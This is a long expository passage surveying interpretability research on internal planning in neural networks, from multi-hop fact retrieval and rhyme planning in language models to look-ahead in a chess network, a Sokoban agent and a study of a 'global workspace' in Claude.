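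The same models could retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time, so they were failing at the second hop. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made no difference. But in Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, much smaller networks, with under 100 million parameters, learned to follow several hops when trained on data full of such problems. A transformer can therefore represent the procedure, and whether it learns it depends on its size and training. The models that failed were also base models without any later training, and Opus 4.5's near-perfect use of tables in the prompt shows that the weakness doesn't persist at larger scales.

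### A chain without a choice

Chaining meets the criterion of *used intermediate results*, at least in the Dallas case, where replacing Texas with another state inside the model changed the capital it named. It also shows some *free recombination*, since the step that turned Texas into Austin also worked for other states and an empire, and models can combine an invented fact with a familiar one. But they fail to combine two invented facts, and they do worse at naming elements than at giving sums, which suggests that a fact isn't equally available for every purpose.

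This kind of chaining fails the test of *open-ended duration*, as any forward pass does, and accuracy falls as links are added, even for Astra. A network that has to answer at once can't go back to Ulm and restart the Danube question, as a person who loses track can.

Chaining does not involve *represented possibilities*, because the bridge is normally a fact, such as that Dallas is in Texas or that Tesla died at 86. When researchers insert California in place of Texas, the model uses a falsehood, but it isn't working out what would follow if Dallas were in California. It has no separate record that Dallas is actually in Texas and that California is only a supposition. It computes with the value it was given, as a calculator would if someone changed a number in its memory.

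A chain doesn't need *compared alternatives* either, because there is only one next step at each point, and the network either finds it or doesn't. If Liu and colleagues are right that many facts become active before attention selects one, several answers may compete. But they would compete on how strongly the question evokes them, as fleeing and fighting do in the winner-take-all network, which is at most proto-deliberation. None of these experiments found a network that worked out the consequences of two different answers and chose between them on that basis.

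Some benchmarks in the time-horizon studies come closer to requiring this. People usually solve sudoku and KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic constraints, by trying possibilities and rejecting the ones that fail. The Tower of London, in which a player rearranges balls on pegs in as few moves as possible, is a standard psychological test of planning.

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
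|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra's perfect scores are on chains and causal questions, while sudoku and KenKen remain difficult. That would make sense if its unwritten reasoning were much better at following steps than at searching among options. The chess and Tower of London scores fit less well, since both rose steeply. The network may compare a few moves internally, or it may have learned to recognize good moves without comparing any, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

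## Planning the rhyme before writing the line

A model writing a rhyming line of poetry can choose among several end words, whereas a model asked for the capital of Texas has only one right answer. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second could end in "rabbit" or "habit", and the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. A language model could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. It could also plan, choosing the end word first and then writing a line that leads to it.

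### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from their Dallas experiment. They asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the circuit back from "rabbit", they found that important parts of it were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the sound and the topic at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

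Features at the word "it" activated features for similar sounds, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", though neither word was in the text yet. The "rabbit" features at the newline then helped activate the features that made the model write "rabbit" at the end of the line. The model could therefore keep an end word in its activations for a whole line before writing it.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem, which affected the final word only when they did it at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

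The earlier words changed too. The "rabbit" features had contributed to the word "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing them removed the comparison from the line. In a poem about moonlight, the second line normally ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about a path and a lone white rabbit. The model didn't always prepare so well for the injected word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote that the bot tried to be "helpful and green".

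Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise.

### Planning forward and planning backward

Choosing "rabbit" in advance is forward planning, and choosing "like a starving" to suit it is backward planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model engages in latent planning, which is planning in its activations rather than in its text, only if it does both. The model must represent some word or concept t, and this representation must cause it both to write t at some point after the next token and to write a context that suits t.

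They explain the second condition with a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it hasn't prepared for "Austin".

Under this definition, evidence from probes alone is also not enough to show planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its future output, but counting doesn't require planning. Hanna and Ameisen give a more realistic case, in which models continued a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal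 less than 10% of the time.

The clearest example that meets the definition is a much shorter plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and they activated features that promote "an".

The ability grew with model size. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but "a" is the more common word. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

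The planned word helped cause the model's choice of article. Removing the planning features made the models worse at producing "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effect mostly depended on intermediate features, so it wasn't simply due to a resemblance between the vectors for "accountant" and "an".

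Hanna and Ameisen test sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the verb depends on the number that follows it. They use these to answer the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

### Why Qwen seldom plans a whole line

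Couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models did much less of this. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Boosting these features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

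To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from a line the model had written with this steering and from one it had written normally. The model then completed both lines while still being steered toward the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the wording of the steered line didn't lead to that rhyme any better than the wording of the normal one.

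A few couplets did show planning over a short phrase. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when the researchers boosted features like this in ordinary stories, even the 14B model produced the target word in a coherent and suitably adapted sentence only 10% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model learning from existing text always receives the correct earlier words, so even if it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

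### Other searches for a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) had already given the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. They checked every step of the line and found no feature that met these conditions. Features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine at the end to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise in this way.

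The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and they found no clear rule for when the model used each. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models toward groups of rhyming words rather than single words. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they took its average activation on lines ending in "-ight", subtracted the average for "-ing" and added 1.5 times the difference at one token. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and all but the models worst at rhyming produced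 the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

The test for backward planning removes the first line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model chose the words before "trick" to lead up to an "-ick" rhyme, it should tend to produce one again when it sees only "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models reproduced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines they wrote while steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as well.

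Maar and colleagues also ran a small arithmetic test to separate planning from improvisation. They gave Gemma3 27B a prompt saying that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it complete "Now there". Steering it toward the answer 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Writing "is" into the prompt without steering never produced a "1", so the steering must have changed the planned answer as well as the verb.

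Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where models store information about the rhyme and whether they use the information stored there. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyming word better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. For example, they replaced the activations for a line ending in "fright" with those for the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear".

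| Lines that switched to the new rhyme | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline, although the newline contained readable information about the rhyme in the other large models too. Gemma's reliance shifted from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carried most of the information between the two positions. Replacing what they copied produced about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's activations at the most effective single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is very large.

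Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign that they had planned the rhyme at the newline before the line. When a prompt stopped just before the rhyme, adding a rhyme feature changed the output only if it was added at or next to the last token. When the model still had to write the whole line, adding the feature at the newline made it start the line with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin also replaced the activations at the newline in every layer with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

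### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree partly because they search different positions in the text. Most open models seem to keep the rhyme at the last word of the first line, so a study that searches only the newline will miss it. Jacopin's results are therefore consistent with those of Maar and colleagues, who could steer small models at the last word but had much success at the newline only with Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

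The last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than the newline after it. A model that reads "fright" has to represent its sound there whether or not it plans ahead. Even if it improvises and retrieves that sound only at the end of the next line, changing "fright" to "fear" will still change the rhyme. A newline has no sound, so a model that uses rhyme information stored there must have moved it there before starting the next line. But it may have moved only the sound, not a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer toward "night" rather than "light", which rhyme with each other, they changed the probabilities by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. By contrast, the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude were for particular words.

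The two tests of backward planning also measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the wording of the second as the only clue to the rhyme, so their test could detect even slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering toward the new sound, so the model could find a rhyme with or without preparation. Models may tend to choose words that make a rhyme easier without building the line around it, which would be consistent with both results.

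Size explains some of the remaining differences, since the ability to plan for "an" clearly grew with it. But Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the newline and the much smaller Gemma2 9B did, so the model family and its training must matter too. The methods also differed. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a word the model had written, while Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words and could have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing everything at the newline avoids that problem, so a hidden plan there is unlikely in those small models. The evidence from Claude supports planning, but it comes from one closed model on which outside researchers can't run the same tools.

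### Whether a goal word is a possibility

When Claude reached the newline, it hadn't written "rabbit" and might never write it. A high score for the next token wouldn't be enough to make the word a *represented possibility*, but Claude represented "rabbit" before writing "His hunger was like a starving", and its choice of those words depended on "rabbit". This is a simple kind of decoupling, because Claude represented the word without writing it immediately. By contrast, Jacopin's small models nearly always wrote an injected word immediately.

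However, this possibility is only a single word, with no sign of a draft line attached, whereas Sloman's traveler considered whole trips, each with its own structure. Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features in Qwen simply represent the word and are also active in texts that involve no planning. "Rabbit" is a goal because of how the rest of the network uses it.

The evidence for *compared alternatives* is much weaker. Claude had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and when the researchers suppressed one, it ended the line with the other. Weakening the cue for fleeing makes the winner-take-all network switch to fighting in the same way. A test for comparison would keep both words active and change what the model represents about the line each would lead to. None of these experiments did that. Until one does, the couplet fits Sloman's proto-deliberative class.

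Nainani and colleagues describe a similar competition in code. The model had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning had active features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right one. They call these competing plans, but the result is no evidence that the model checked either formula before writing one.

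Claude does better on *used intermediate results*, because changing the planned word changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The "green" experiment also shows some *free recombination*, because a feature from one poem could guide the model to new lines in unrelated poems. A routine specific to the carrot and rabbit couplet couldn't do that. The mechanisms in the open models look more specialized. Two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question, and Qwen uses different mechanisms for "an" and for couplets.

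The plan can last as many tokens as the line takes, but choosing the word at the newline still fails the test of *open-ended duration*. The model could reconsider at a later token, but it would then have to work around the words it had already written.

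## Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games make it easier to test whether a network compares alternatives. The consequences of ending a line of verse with "rabbit" rather than "habit" are hard to specify, but every chess move has definite consequences, and a strong engine can work out the best sequence of moves. Researchers can therefore search a network for a representation of a particular future move, edit that representation, and see whether the network's current move changes.

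### A rook move two turns away

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. On its own, the network chooses each move in one forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a column for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token, and attention can carry information between any two squares. It scores a move using the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

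Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. They discarded the ones that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, then kept about 22,500 that the full network got right. In one of these, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as a move, the rook move is the third.

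For each puzzle, they made a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the copy, and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the right move. In the knight puzzle, the square that mattered most in the early layers was h6, where the change had been made. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

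The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

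One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as the 29 "rook heads" for rooks. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, which should hide what the piece could do from there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

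A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

These results are good evidence of *represented possibilities*. Leela's choice of the knight move depends on activations that represent the rook move, which belongs to a position that doesn't exist yet. But the selection favored puzzles with sacrifices. The opponent captured on the first move's landing square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the selected puzzles without such a capture. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play, so they didn't test whether Leela compares it with another line.

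### Two lines of play in one pass

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh seemed close to the limit of its look-ahead, since a probe could identify it only with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. But it mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and another head was more active in other lines, so the mechanism is partly specialized.

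Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where it gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Altering the activations at the landing square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa.

Some of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities add up to 1 and anything that weakens B helps A. But B became weaker because of a change to its continuation, while the board stayed the same. This is close to what the test for *compared alternatives* requires. The head in layer 12 carried information along each line separately, and a search program also works out its lines separately before it compares their scores. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Leela's network reasons in parallel.

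Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around h4 favors a knight sacrifice. The activations at h4 would then reflect a cue in the present position, not a consequence the network had worked out. Most of this evidence also leaves out the opponent's replies, which a search program depends on. Altering the activations at the squares of those replies had little direct effect on Leela, though probes could find some information about them. In many of these puzzles, the reply may be too obvious to need much computation.

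Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final step to its middle layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solved but the final output didn't. All the signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

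The network could often have corrected its mistakes by separately evaluating the position after each possible move. Besides choosing moves, it estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Comparing moves within a single pass is therefore less reliable than running the network on each resulting position and comparing the estimates.

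### Grandmaster chess without search

A program can play chess well without searching at the time of the move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, a program runs the transformer once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

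The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. This is amortized optimization on a large scale, because Stockfish searched in advance and the network learned to approximate the results.

| | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
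|---|---|---|
| The new transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still makes a large difference. Leela is rated 566 points above its network without search, which on the usual rating scale means it would score about 96% in a match between them. The tournament ratings aren't comparable with the rating against people, since the same transformer was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess.

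Ruoss and colleagues offer a rival explanation for Leela's strength. Leela's network also learned from the results of searches, so it could evaluate positions well enough to replace much of the search otherwise needed. This is compatible with the evidence for look-ahead, because training a network to predict the results of search may teach it to do a short search itself. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer may have learned to do so, since it resembles Leela in architecture and strength. Only experiments on its activations, like the ones on Leela, could show how it reaches its scores, since the playing results can't settle whether it searches.

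The program compares alternatives by scoring about 30 legal moves and choosing the one with the highest score. But this comparison happens outside the network, which may have learned to score each move without working out its consequences.

### Plans that grow in Sokoban

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied Sokoban agent has a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It learned by trial and error from rewards, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning routine.

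In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Sokoban agent. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first represented a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became steadily more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers.

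They then edited the plans in levels that had a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the direction that started the long route. The agent normally took the short route. With the edit in the last layer, it solved the level by walking the long route 98.8% of the time and by pushing a box along it 80.6% of the time. With random vectors, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans therefore guided the agent's behavior, but the experiment doesn't isolate the comparison of routes, because the edit both ruled out one route and promoted the other.

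Extra time also helped the agent solve levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six waiting steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels it could solve only with the extra time, it had been putting the first box on a target about four steps too early. It also gained time on its own by walking in circles without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved 60% faster per step while it circled. Making it wait six steps first eliminated about three quarters of the early circling.

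This is a limited form of *open-ended duration*. The agent keeps planning when its plan is poor, and the additional computation improves the result. But the benefit shrinks slightly after 16 waiting steps, and the agent fails in long zigzag corridors once the grid reaches 16 by 16, however long it waits. An agent in *Looped Actor* (2026) can vary the number of loops before each move. In levels it solved, it used about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to difficulty.

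Recurrence can partly replace layers. According to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence kept improving with more layers but still performed worse. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, which is expected if a network can carry out the steps of a short search in successive layers.

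### How the Sokoban agent chooses a route

The 2024 study of waiting time tentatively concluded that the agent didn't search, because it found no sign that the agent held several plans at once and no mechanism that chose between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network by an overlapping team, found both. It identified individual channels (sets of activations with one value per square) that store the plan. If the "right" channel is active at a square, the agent intends to push a box at that square to the right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels.

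The network's weights extend routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles create negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can develop. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking.

The researchers built a Sokoban level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

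In the last stage, options compete in a winner-take-all process, as fleeing and fighting do, but each option's strength depends on where it leads. Values spread back to the start of each route, negative from a dead end and positive from the target. The agent prefers shorter routes because they usually connect to the target first, not because it stores their lengths. Because the choice depends on which route connects first, the researchers were able to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

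This is the clearest case so far of *compared alternatives*. The network represents two structured routes, evaluates whether each can succeed, and acts on the result. The comparison is crude. The network doesn't explicitly score each complete plan, and the tie between the two routes came from a level designed to produce it. But the researchers found the same selection mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately. The network also shows some *free recombination*, though only within Sokoban. It was trained on 10 by 10 grids but solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers made its route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger.

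### Unused paths in language models

Language models also retain information about options they don't take. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small GPT-style models to find a path between two points in a network of numbered nodes. The prompt listed the links in random order, and the model had to write the nodes along a path. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes.

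The researchers compressed the model's activations over the prompt into a short code X, and each path into a code Y. They then calculated the mutual information, I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], which measures how much can be learned about one code from the other and is zero if they are independent. In problems the model solved, they compared the information about the correct path, which it had not yet written, with the information about the decoy. For models trained in the usual way, the ratio was 7.6 on paths of four nodes, where they solved 92% of the problems, and 1.45 on paths of six, where they solved 60%.

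The activations therefore distinguished the unused correct path from the decoy, but that doesn't show that the model compared the two correct paths. A model that marks every node from which the goal can be reached would retain information about both, whichever one it wrote. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly objects that such a signal may come from representing how the environment is connected rather than from working out the consequences of each option. The two paths were also equally good, so the model didn't need to compare them.

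Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured averages over many problems and didn't edit the activations, so their results also can't show that the model used the information. In the rhyming experiments, Ma and Rui found information at the newline that most of the large models didn't use. An experiment like Cruz's would change the model's representation of a later node on one path, without changing the prompt, and check whether the model switched to the other path.

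Ambiguous sentences raise the same difficulty. A reader of "While the man hunted the deer ran away" may at first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that language models activate features for both readings of such sentences. A model can have both readings active without working out what would follow from either, so this finding alone is consistent with proto-deliberation.

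The Leela results show that a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2 can use future moves within a fixed number of layers, so a language model could in principle do the same. But Leela receives the whole board at once, has a column for every square, and learned a single game from the results of searches. A language model reads from left to right, and most of its training text leaves out the alternatives that the writers rejected. Training therefore puts much less pressure on it to devote its layers to looking ahead in any one kind of problem.

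The Sokoban agent is less like an ordinary language model than Leela is, because its plans develop over repeated runs through the same layers. If a standard transformer compares options before it writes anything, it has to do so in one pass through its layers. Leela also works in one pass, but the evidence that it compares options is weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban agent does.

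## Flexible and automatic processing inside Claude

Leela uses all its layers for one game, while a language model must use its layers for every kind of text. Much of that work is routine, such as making a verb agree with its subject. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that Claude also has a second kind of processing, in which a small set of representations can be used for whatever task is in the prompt. If so, the division between the two kinds of processing may fall within a single forward pass.

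### Global workspace theory

The researchers took their hypothesis from neuroscience. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialized processors that work in parallel, mostly in isolation and without awareness. In his theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. The person can then report it, reason with it and put it to new uses. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement this. In their version, pieces of information compete to enter the workspace, and the winner enters suddenly, in a self-amplifying burst of activity they call ignition.

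In this theory, planning a shopping trip requires the workspace, while keeping your balance does not. The Anthropic researchers asked whether Claude has representations that it can report, call up on request, reason with and use for many tasks, and whether its routine processing works without them. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

They started with the ability to report. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later.

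Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream vector h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t. The final layer's vectors will then change a little too, at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix that records how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

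J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step. This rescales the vector (norm), computes a score for every token (with the matrix W_U) and turns the scores into probabilities:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of words. The method averages over unrelated passages because a direction may promote a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The average keeps the directions that make a word available in general, even when the model is about to write something else.

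The lens supplies one vector per token at each layer. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, some combination of these vectors could probably reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore limit the J-space to activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of Claude's activations never explained more than about 10% of their variance.

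The researchers number layers by percentage, so layer 50 is halfway through the network. Before about layer 38 the readouts are mostly noise, and after about layer 92 they are mostly predictions of the next token. The workspace, if there is one, lies between those two points.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space readout just before Claude answered "Soccer". To test whether the J-space influenced the answer or only reflected a decision made elsewhere, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activation and left everything else unchanged. Claude then said that it had been thinking of rugby.

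The same kind of swap changes the middle step of a two-hop question. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although the prompt never mentions it. With "ant" in place of "spider", Claude answers 6. On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

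Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the later layers worked out the number of legs from the animal. If the animal swap worked by changing the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained a little of the answer 8, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also checked whether the J-space has a special role or is just one of several places where they could have made the edit. They built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this vector into its J-space part, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping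 the remainder changed it 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

Opus 4.5 works out ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 in steps. In the readout, 21 ranked first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the last few layers. Replacing 21 with another value changed the answer accordingly, but only when the replacement was made at around layer 71.

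A further test on Sonnet 4.5 shows that Claude uses each intermediate value in the rest of the calculation. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, Claude's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The readout also contained "doubled", and changing this to "tripled" produced 70 as well. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The first addition apparently takes place outside the J-space, which receives only its result, so even this short calculation seems to combine both kinds of processing.

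Rhymes work in a similar way. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude normally wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When "fight" was replaced with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so this couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

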